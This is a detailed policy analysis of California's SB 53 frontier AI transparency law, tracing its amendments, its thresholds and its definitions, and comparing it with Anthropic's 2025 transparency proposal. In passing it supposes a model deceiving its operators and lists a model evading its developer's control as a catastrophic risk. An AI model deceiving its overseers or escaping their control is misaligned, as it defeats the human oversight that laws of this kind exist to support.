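The proposal's largest omission is any outside check. In October 2024 Anthropic had asked for almost the same disclosures, along with "some mechanism to verify the accuracy of these statements", but the July 2025 proposal left out the mechanism. Anthropic had also suggested in 2024 that regulators could deal with weak frameworks by setting standards for them, or by comparing them and holding to account any company that fell obviously short. Of these remedies, the proposal kept only the word "unreasonable" in front of "risk" and a short list of dangers that every framework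 must cover. The list did not include cyberattacks, which Anthropic had discussed at length in 2024.

Anthropic did not explain these changes in either text, but politics may be part of the reason. The day the proposal was published, Axios reported in *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) that the Trump administration was focused on AI competition and had no interest in strict rules. Axios also called transparency a light-touch approach to policy.

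Outside checks also faced practical obstacles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that third parties with secure access to non-public information should rigorously verify developers' safety claims, but acknowledges that standards for this work are only beginning to emerge. It found that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that when assessors get inside access, the developer can influence when they work, what they look at and what they publish. A law requiring audits in 2025 would have had to create much of the auditing profession. Anthropic could have asked for a smaller step, such as requiring companies to disclose whether outsiders had tested a model and for how long, as the California report had recommended three weeks earlier.

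The proposal also would not have required developers to report incidents. A system card describes a model at release. If a developer discovered a month later that criminals were using the model to plan an attack, or that the model was deceiving its operators, the proposal would not have required the company to tell anyone. Yet in its comments on SB 1047, Anthropic had objected only to the short deadline for such reports.

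The proposal does little to cover models that a company uses only internally. The duties to finish a framework and publish a system card both depend on "deployment", which Anthropic did not define. If the word means release to customers, a developer could run its most capable model internally for months without publishing any test results. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies can use such systems to automate research, speed up critical business processes and handle sensitive data, where outsiders see very little. They reviewed the American and European rules of 2025 and found that ambiguity about scope could let internal systems escape the obligations. Anthropic's outline has the same ambiguity. It would require a company to publish the framework under which it is currently "developing and evaluating" models, so the public would know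 the company's rules for unreleased models but not how any particular model had performed.

Finally, Anthropic named no sum for the penalties, so a law could follow its whole outline and still set fines too small to deter any covered company. How much a fine deters depends on the size of the company that pays it. In October 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put the company's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year. At that rate, the roughly $10 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest models it covered is about half a day's revenue.

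### Reception

Some advocates of regulation welcomed having a specific proposal. Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the newsletter The Deep View that it was "nice to see a concrete plan coming from industry", since many chief executives call for regulation and then attack each actual proposal. The newsletter itself called the requirements better than nothing but modest, since they amounted to publishing documents and not lying about them.

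It was harsher about self-certification, which it compared to "oil companies writing environmental reports". It would have preferred third-party auditors, though it acknowledged that it was difficult to decide who was qualified and to keep auditors up to date with the technology. The California report had drawn the same lesson from the oil industry.

Anthropic has no full answer to this criticism. The ban on lying is a partial one, because it puts a company at legal risk if an employee reveals that its certificate was false. Later in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for "publicly-verifiable standards". The public could verify some things, such as whether a system card included a result for every test the company's framework promised. But readers could not tell whether the company had run a test competently or reported the result honestly, which an auditor would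 check. In 2026 Anthropic came to agree with much of the critics' view. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures for the most powerful AI systems".

Critics also observed that Anthropic was asking the law to require what it already did. The company didn't dispute this. Its post modelled the new duty on the existing policies of four leading developers and argued that a practice required by law is harder to drop. Anthropic repeated the point in December 2025, writing that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. The requirement would therefore have an immediate benefit for companies without a framework, and a later one for companies that already had a framework, when keeping it became difficult.

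This invites the suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules that would cost it little and its rivals more. Reason magazine had already made a similar charge in June, in response to Amodei's New York Times essay. Its article *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that when the head of an established firm calls for more regulation, readers should suspect an attempt to reduce competition.

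Amodei replied to such claims in October 2025. He wrote that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The July post did suggest one, but with a threshold only a fifth as high. He went further in an August 2026 post on X, quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), writing that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage.

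The exemption answers the objection for small companies, but not for a large rival that would have to build a framework from scratch. That rival would need to write a policy, follow it, run some tests and publish a summary, and those costs seem unlikely to keep a company with $100 million in revenue out of the market. The objection would be stronger against a licensing scheme, where an incumbent could hope that officials would turn its competitors away.

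The federal government didn't take up the idea. When the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan later in July, Anthropic praised much of it, including its support for research on controlling AI systems, but said it would have liked more on transparency. The company still preferred a single national standard, though it repeated that if the federal government failed to act, nobody should stop the states from protecting their citizens.

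## How SB 53 was amended between July and September 2025

When Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025, SB 53 contained only the whistleblower rules and the plan for CalCompute. Senator Wiener rewrote the bill the next day to make the largest AI developers publish their safety plans. Lawmakers strengthened that version in July, then weakened it in early September, about a week before the final votes.

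### The expanded bill of 8 July

The short version of SB 53 passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12–0 on 1 July, the day the US Senate struck out the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. LegiScan dates Wiener's rewrite to 8 July, and Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported it that evening, California time.

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping to develop it and lobbying for it. SB 53's three sponsors were the youth-led advocacy group Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode AI (2025) announced on 9 July that the new provisions drew on the recommendations of Newsom's expert group.

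Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the new text for a hearing the following week. The bill applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer would have to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risks, reduced them and protected its model weights. It would also have to publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments for each new model, and its assessments of the risks from models that it used only internally.

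The rewritten bill gave developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General, banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers or violations. It left the penalty amounts blank.

### The July hearing

The privacy committee heard the bill on 16 July. Its staff thought the new text relied too heavily on the companies' own word, and compared it to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, which exempted developers with $100 million or less in annual revenue, a figure the staff took from Anthropic's post. Other developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a capability dangerous, disclose whether they could shut a model down, and, from 2030, hire independent auditors. The amendments also specified penalties, with a maximum of $10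 million for a developer that repeatedly and knowingly endangered lives.

Nobody voted against the bill, though LegiScan lists the count as both 9 to 0 and 10 to 0. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the committee, said that under the bill companies would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

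Supporters included Common Sense Media, the service workers' union SEIU California, the University of California and several AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research. Two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright. Part of Chamber of Progress's letter criticised a $100 million threshold on computing cost that was in the March version but had since been removed.

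The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Among other changes, they wanted protocols to contain less detail, arguing that publishing security practices could help attackers get around them. They wanted developers to be allowed to use existing model cards in place of a new report, and to have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them. They also objected to letting the Attorney General decide who was covered.

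The associations' broadest complaint was that the bill singled out large developers even though a small company could also build a dangerous model, as the California report had said of DeepSeek. They wanted coverage to depend on a test of a model's capabilities, which would have exempted large harmless models and included small dangerous ones. But the expert group had already judged that such tests were not ready.

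### OpenAI and Meta

Neither OpenAI nor Meta registered a position with the committee, but OpenAI did appeal to the governor. On 11 August, its chief lobbyist, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a parallel framework elsewhere, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the EU code, and it already had a federal agreement to have its models tested for capabilities that bear on national security. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers.

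Lehane argued that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that no state can match. That is true of testing, but SB 53 was mainly about public disclosure. A company could let a federal agency test its models without telling the public anything. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* noted in September that the EU's rules also have companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. Lehane's proposal would therefore have let OpenAI satisfy California without disclosing to the public what the bill was meant to make public.

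The law may include a small part of the request. The September text let a state agency designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for SB 53's incident reporting if they were at least as strict. Signing the EU code did not qualify as a substitute. By July 2026, OpenAI viewed the law more favourably. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed it among the laws moving the country towards a common baseline.

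Meta confirmed on 26 August that it was setting up a political action committee for California elections. According to The Jakarta Post's *Meta to back pro-AI candidates in California* (2025), the committee would support candidates of either party who favoured lighter AI regulation. After SB 53 passed, however, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that the bill was "a step in that direction", with room for improvement (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*).

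### The September amendments

The Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 1 on 29 August. Wiener then amended it again on the Assembly floor on 5 September, so heavily that the Assembly sent it back to the privacy committee for another hearing.

In a second analysis, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the changes since July were meant "to address opposition concerns". Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with interested parties, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode AI also said the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and others, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Neither said who had asked for which change. The administration had the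 most leverage because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could veto this one.

The amendments kept many provisions in a weaker form. The full set of duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and smaller frontier developers had lighter duties. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and companies would send their internal risk assessments to the state confidentially.

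The trade associations got much of what they wanted, including the use of model cards and less detail in the published documents. In July they had objected to calling contractors "employees" but had suggested protecting both groups under a different name. The September text went further than they had asked by leaving contractors out.

### What the bill lost

The amendments removed four provisions without a real replacement. The staff listed the audits and the Attorney General's rule-making power among the cuts but didn't mention the other two, which can be found only by comparing the July and September texts.

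From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen all the material relevant to the developer's protocol and judged whether the developer had substantially complied with it, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent a summary to the Attorney General.

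The audit would have caught a company that skipped tests it had promised to run, but a company with a weak protocol could still have passed, because the audit would not have judged the protocol's quality. The usual objection was that there were too few qualified auditors. The committee had already answered it by allowing four years for the profession to grow, and had argued that the requirement would help create the market. With the clause removed, California needs a new statute to require audits, even if there are enough qualified auditors by 2030.

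Developers would have had to state in their protocols whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. SB 1047 would have required the ability itself. The disclosure would have been almost no burden for companies. Under the September text, large developers must instead describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, which they can do without mentioning shutdown.

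From 2027, the Attorney General could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation every year, but not to cover poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. If one of those developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the Legislature.

The September text gave the task to the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The trade associations had argued that legislators should decide a law's scope and had suggested a yearly legislative review, which is close to the final arrangement. This approach is more democratic but slower. The expert group and Newsom had both wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology, but under the arrangement his administration helped negotiate, any update needs a new bill.

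**Reports of newly crossed thresholds.** Under the July amendments, critical safety incidents included a model reaching one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. If a model in testing reached its developer's threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon six months before release, the developer would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General. Without the clause, the state may have to wait for the transparency report that accompanies the release, or for one of the developer's confidential summaries of internal risks.

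The clause was flawed because each company would have set the thresholds that triggered its own reports, and so would have had a reason to set them high or word them vaguely.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic, which was not on the list of supporters in July, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the floor amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic still preferred a federal law, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

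Anthropic praised the bill for putting the expert group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. That praise overstated the bill's provision for verification, since lawmakers had just removed the audit requirement and disclosure alone does more to support trust than to verify developers' claims.

Anthropic also asked for three improvements. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but worried that some powerful models would fall below it. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. A few weeks earlier, the July version of the bill had partly covered these last two requests by requiring "specific detail" and giving the Attorney General rule-making power. Anthropic did not ask for the audits, the shutdown disclosure or the threshold reports.

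Anthropic's letter of support to the Assembly was much the same as its public post, but in place of the three requests it had a remark that no major piece of legislation is perfect.

### The final votes and the signing

The privacy committee held its second hearing on 11 September. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. The California Labor Federation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had joined the supporters, while the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association had joined the opponents. An Anthropic lobbyist spoke briefly in support.

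The trade associations thanked Wiener for his changes but kept their position. In a joint letter, they objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error and to the lack of a right to cure. The July amendments had included a 30-day right to cure for a first minor breach, but the September text dropped it. The associations also repeated that the bill covered only companies with $500 million in revenue. This was no longer accurate because smaller frontier developers now had to publish a basic report and disclose critical safety incidents.

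Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He replied that he couldn't speak for them. The associations that did speak have large technology companies as members, so a company could leave the objections to them and avoid a public fight. Dixon also asked whether dangerous actors would stay under the revenue threshold. Wiener said he was striking a balance and did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google or OpenAI.

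The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 29 to 8 on 13 September, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) reported the bill's final passage that day. No senator had voted against the shorter version in May.

Wiener's office then published endorsements to encourage the governor to sign. One came from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

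Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In the press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), he said that the law protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive. His office said that the law filled a gap left by the federal government and built on the California report. It did not mention Anthropic. The report's three leaders were a little more reserved, saying in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles they had set out.

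### Where the provisions came from

California officials consistently traced the bill to the California report. The Legislature declared in the bill's opening findings that the expert group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The committee's staff quoted the report beside nearly every major provision, and Wiener and Newsom both credited it.

All this shows that the drafters knew the report and wanted people to connect it with the bill, but it's weaker evidence that the report gave them their ideas. Newsom had commissioned the report and would decide whether to sign the bill, so Wiener had good reason to present the bill as based on the report, whatever the bill's real origin. The trade associations also quoted the report in arguing against the bill. As the bill shrank, the staff described its link to the report more cautiously. In July they wrote that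 it integrated "many aspects" of the report, and in September that it incorporated "some" of the recommendations.

The expert group cannot have originated the ideas of published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and audits, because SB 1047 included them in 2024, before the group existed. The committee's staff gave the group some credit for the internal reporting channel for employees, but it cannot have originated that either, because SB 53 had one by March 2025, when the group had only just published a draft.

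New York's Legislature passed a bill with similar provisions, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, and it was awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul while California debated SB 53. According to the California staff, the RAISE Act required large developers to have a safety protocol, protected whistleblowers and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for breaking its transparency rules were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In July the staff also listed independent audits, which they called arguably the biggest difference from SB 53. Their September comparison no longer mentioned audits in the RAISE Act, so the version that passed may not have required them.

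The report's influence is easier to see in details that those other bills lacked. Under the 8 July text, the Attorney General had to consider, when redefining a large developer, how early a developer could know that it was covered, how simple that was to determine and whether outsiders could check it. The expert group had compared thresholds on almost the same points. The text also required developers to disclose how much early access outside testers had, as the group had recommended. Matches this specific are unlikely to be coincidence, and they are better evidence of the report's influence than citations are.

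Anthropic's influence on the bill is harder to judge. Its blog post of 7 July almost certainly wasn't the source of the protocols, model reports or whistleblower rules in the long, detailed bill of 8 July. Anthropic could still have influenced the bill earlier. It had been asking for published protocols since its letter of July 2024, and Wiener may have seen its proposal before the post appeared. It's equally possible that Anthropic knew what Wiener was drafting.

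A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that both texts copied what companies were already doing. The Legislature noted in its findings that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to safety protocols and to releasing the results of risk assessments. Anthropic's 2023 policy was the earliest of those documents, so its example may have influenced the law more than the company's lobbying did in 2025.

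Changes made after 7 July are a fairer test of the proposal's influence. Three of the July amendments moved the bill towards the proposal: the $100 million revenue test, a ban on false statements about compliance with the protocol, and a 30-day right to cure. The committee's staff credited Anthropic only with the revenue test. The other two may not reflect its influence, since 30 days is an obvious period to choose and the bill's original ban on false statements about managing risk arguably covered compliance already. By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million and the right to cure had been removed.

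The September cuts also brought the bill closer to Anthropic's proposal, which had never included audits, shutdown disclosure or threshold reports. But the trade associations, and perhaps the governor's office, were pressing for a lighter bill at the same time. The dates and citations are not enough to separate their influence from Anthropic's. That would require the correspondence between these parties and Wiener's office, or an account from someone who was in the negotiations.

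## Which developers and which risks are covered

SB 53 uses a computing threshold and a revenue threshold to determine which companies must publish a safety framework. The Assembly committee's staff credited the revenue threshold to Anthropic.

### The thresholds and their history

Anthropic's two example thresholds, $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in research or capital spending, were both about money. Its post gave no number for computing or test results. The two examples can point in opposite directions, because a company can spend investors' money on research for years before it sells much. Anthropic also left it unclear whether either figure alone should bring a company under the rules or whether lawmakers should pick one. (In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.)

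California had already tried several tests for which developers to cover. SB 1047 combined computing with training cost, the March 2025 version of SB 53 used only cost, and Wiener's 8 July rewrite used only computing. The rewrite included a finding that the computing threshold captured "only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The enacted law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), omits this finding.

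The revenue test appeared a week after the rewrite, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the July hearing. The analysis quoted the California report's advice to use computing only as a first filter, then said that Wiener had agreed to a second test, under which a large developer also needed more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The staff wanted to spare smaller start-ups. They called the figure "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited the company's post, then nine days old, in a footnote.

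This is the best evidence that Anthropic's proposal changed the bill. The change went against the California report's warning about general measures of company size, which the staff didn't quote, though the trade associations quoted it at length in September. The staff also didn't take up Anthropic's other example, the $1 billion in research or capital spending.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the September hearing, listed the increase to $500 million but gave no reason for that number.

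The September text also changed how the thresholds work. In July, a company that met both tests had every duty, and any other company had none. The law instead has two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each model it releases and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against covered employees who raise concerns. Only a large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue, must also write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. According to the law firm Goodwin, the civil penalties of up to $1 million also apply only to large frontier developers.

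The September changes also gave some duties to companies with no revenue, although the staff described the changes as a narrowing. Amodei later described SB 53 as exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which is true of the main duties but not the basic ones.

The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. The July text counted only the developer's own revenue, so a large company could have stayed under the threshold by keeping its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. The revenue of an investor with a small stake still doesn't count, because such an investor doesn't control the developer.

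Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, the main duties apply late to fast-growing companies. A developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not take them on until January 2028.

### Three invented companies

Three invented companies, none of which has a parent or affiliates, show how much the choice of test matters:

- **Alder** trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned $50 million last year and spent $1.5 billion on research.
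- **Birch** also used 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned $300 million and spent well under $1 billion on research and equipment.
- **Cedar** earned $100 billion, but its largest model took only 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Company | Anthropic's examples of July 2025 | SB 53 as amended in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | In, if research spending is enough | No duties | Basic duties |
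| Birch | In, if revenue is enough | All duties | Basic duties |
| Cedar | Depends on a computing figure that Anthropic did not give | No duties | No duties |

A law that used only Anthropic's revenue figure would have covered Birch but not Alder, and one that used only the spending figure would have covered Alder but not Birch. To cover both companies, a law would have needed to include both figures and apply to any company that met either one.

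Alder and Birch have the same duties under SB 53. The September amendments gave Alder duties it would not have had under the July version and removed most of the duties Birch would have had. Cedar has no duties under either version, although its model is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The table leaves out the Attorney General's rule-making power in the July version, which could have been used to cover any well-resourced company at the frontier. Alder would fit that description, and Cedar might too if its model performed as well as its rivals' larger models.

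### Capable models below the computing threshold

Cedar's case illustrates the usual objection to computing thresholds, that a model can be dangerous without being expensive to train. The law deals with one simple way around the threshold by counting the computing used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it by reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Lawmakers added this rule in July.

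Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", is harder to deal with. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warned that developers could use it to bypass SB 53 and suggested counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total.

The distillation loophole is smaller than Curl suggested when one company trains both the teacher and the student. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must have a framework that applies to the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report. A rival that distils someone else's model may have no duties at all.

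The July version of SB 53 would have handled distilled models better. A large developer's safety protocol had to cover all its foundation models, including small ones. The developer could leave a model out only by explaining why it posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from the bill. Trade associations had complained that the July rule made developers justify leaving a model out. That requirement would have been useful for distilled models, because the developer is the one who knows how capable they are.

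Curl also raised the problem of companies that build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of such models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the law counted Alibaba's computing towards the total, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer. It might not know this, since Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen.

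The definition of a frontier developer seems to exclude Airbnb. It applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and Airbnb would have used only a small fraction of that amount. Curl's article does not discuss this phrase. But on this reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which sell AI tools for programmers and lawyers, could also fine-tune a powerful open-weight model and release it without any duties under SB 53. Curl recommended counting all the computing behind a model but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Cursor and exclude Airbnb, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means.

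SB 53 does not cover specialised models, however much computing they use, because it defines a frontier model as a type of foundation model, one trained on broad data and designed for general use. The committee's analysis described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In six hours the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 53 would not apply to a system like that. Newsom had criticised the same gap in SB 1047.

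The threshold will also get less accurate over time. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) pointed out that more models could pass 10^26 operations as computing technology advances and investment continues, which would bring more developers under the law. The committee's staff cited a projection that the largest training runs would use about 100 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If that is right, a fixed threshold would come to cover models well behind the frontier. The California report had also pointed out that models below the threshold would become more capable.

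The Legislature accepted part of this objection. It declared in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then need to pass more legislation.

Lowering SB 53's computing threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would have been a simpler improvement than the capability tests the trade associations wanted. Cedar would have had to write a framework, but small developers would have taken on only the basic duties, because the revenue test already exempts them from the main ones, including the framework.

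### Rich companies with few sales

Alder shows the weakness of the revenue test. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research isn't small, and with a model of that size it isn't obviously behind. Alder can afford to write a safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to, and if it releases no model, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report either. The public might learn nothing about how Alder handles its risks until it had $500 million in sales.

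A practical argument for using revenue is that companies already calculate it for their accounts, whereas they have some freedom in deciding what to call research. Revenue also becomes a better test as computing gets cheaper. According to the bill, a company that reached 10^26 operations in July 2025 was spending hundreds of millions of dollars, so few poor companies needed protection from the rules. If the same amount of computing later costs a few million dollars, many companies that pass the computing test will be small.

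That is a reason to keep the revenue test, but not to rely on it alone. Anthropic's spending example would have covered Alder without affecting any company without a billion dollars to spend. The committee's staff had access to that figure, since the post gives it in the same sentence as the $100 million they cited.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Anthropic and California both left out harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Anthropic's outline covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and misaligned models that "cause significant harm". It set no threshold for deaths or damage.

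SB 53's definition is longer, and every part of it has to be met. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must come from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

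1. Provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The frameworks, the risk assessments, and some of the incident reports and whistleblower protections depend on this definition.

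Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 cover largely the same weapons risks but define autonomy risks differently. If a user tells a model to steal from banks and it does so unsupervised for weeks, the model is doing what its user wanted, so it is not misaligned in Anthropic's sense and the case falls outside Anthropic's definition. California's definition has no test of intent, so it covers the case if the model takes more than $1 billion in one incident. If a model instead acts against everyone's wishes and kills ten people, that is significant harm under Anthropic's definition but too small for California's. Overall, SB 53 covers more kinds of conduct but requires a much larger disaster.

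Chamber of Progress objected in July that the idea of a model evading control had no clear technical criteria, and the final law doesn't supply any. The gap is less of a problem for developers because the risk must involve mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a model that merely ignores an instruction will rarely pose a risk on that scale.

### How the July wording differed

Wiener's text of 8 July, like the March version, set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The committee's amendments broadened the bill by cutting the number to 50, where it stayed. The staff's explanation of the amendments didn't mention this change, which appears only in the marked-up text.

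SB 53's coverage of cyberattacks narrowed before it became law. The July version's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose a criminal group asks a model to find weaknesses in a power company's network and write the malicious code, then launches the attack itself. Hospitals lose power and 60 people die. Under the July wording, a foreseeable risk of this disaster would have counted as catastrophic because the model assisted in a cyberattack. Under the law, it probably would not count, because people directed the attack. If the group had given one general instruction and left the model to do the rest, the risk probably would count. The law does not define "meaningful", so it's unclear whether the risk would count if somebody approved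 each step without understanding it.

The weapons clause has no such condition, so it covers a model that gives expert help with a pathogen to a terrorist, even if the terrorist makes every decision. The September analysis still justified the definition partly on the grounds that a frontier model can write the code for a virus or other malware. Under the new wording, writing that code for a human attacker is not enough to meet the definition.

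The trade associations had asked for something like this. In July they argued that existing software could already assist in a cyberattack, and they listed matters that the definition should leave out: blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, contributions that were not material, and cyber threats. The law has exclusions for three of these:

- information from a model, if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model;
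- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

The associations also got part of what they wanted on cyber threats, but SB 53 still covers extortion and theft by false pretences. The exclusions may not have come from their letter, since SB 1047 had similar ones for public information and non-material contributions. Anthropic's outline is an unlikely source because it contains no exclusions.

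The exclusion for public information puts the California report's idea of marginal risk into law. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, so two developers cannot each excuse their own model by pointing out that the other's gives the same dangerous answer. The exclusion applies only to information, so practical help for a novice in the laboratory could still count.

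Two other changes reduced the financial harms that count. The 8 July text added up the damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the law counts only the damage from a single incident. If a model carried out ten separate thefts of $200 million each as part of one scheme, the $2 billion total would have met the July test but would not meet the law's. The September amendments specified that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. If a cyberattack did $100 million of damage to a bank and reduced its market value by $2 billion, only the $100 million would count.

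### The yearly review of definitions

Anthropic wanted periodic reviews of the thresholds, and SB 53 requires one every year. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, although Orrick described the law as "designed to evolve" and Curl wrote that the department could update the definition of a frontier model.

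The California Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and must align with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* web page, the department invited comments on each definition until 1 June 2026 and warned that it might publish all comments with the senders' names.

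The law also directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check and that a company can apply before training. The committee's staff thought the department might recommend criteria based on what models can do, but a computing threshold fits these preferences better. The preferences would still allow the department to recommend a lower computing threshold.

The department could also address Alder's case by recommending an added test of research spending, since its task includes making sure that the definition of a large frontier developer applies to "well-resourced" companies. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the wording on cyberattacks will stay as it is unless a legislator takes it up separately.

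A state register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the department's first report as due on 1 January 2027. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. If legislators acted on the report at the same pace, new definitions would take effect in January 2028.

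## Published safety frameworks and model reports

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it handles catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report on each new model at release. Anthropic's proposal calls for the same two kinds of document, a secure development framework and a system card. Neither sets a required level of model safety, but SB 53 requires companies to address more subjects.

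### What a framework must cover

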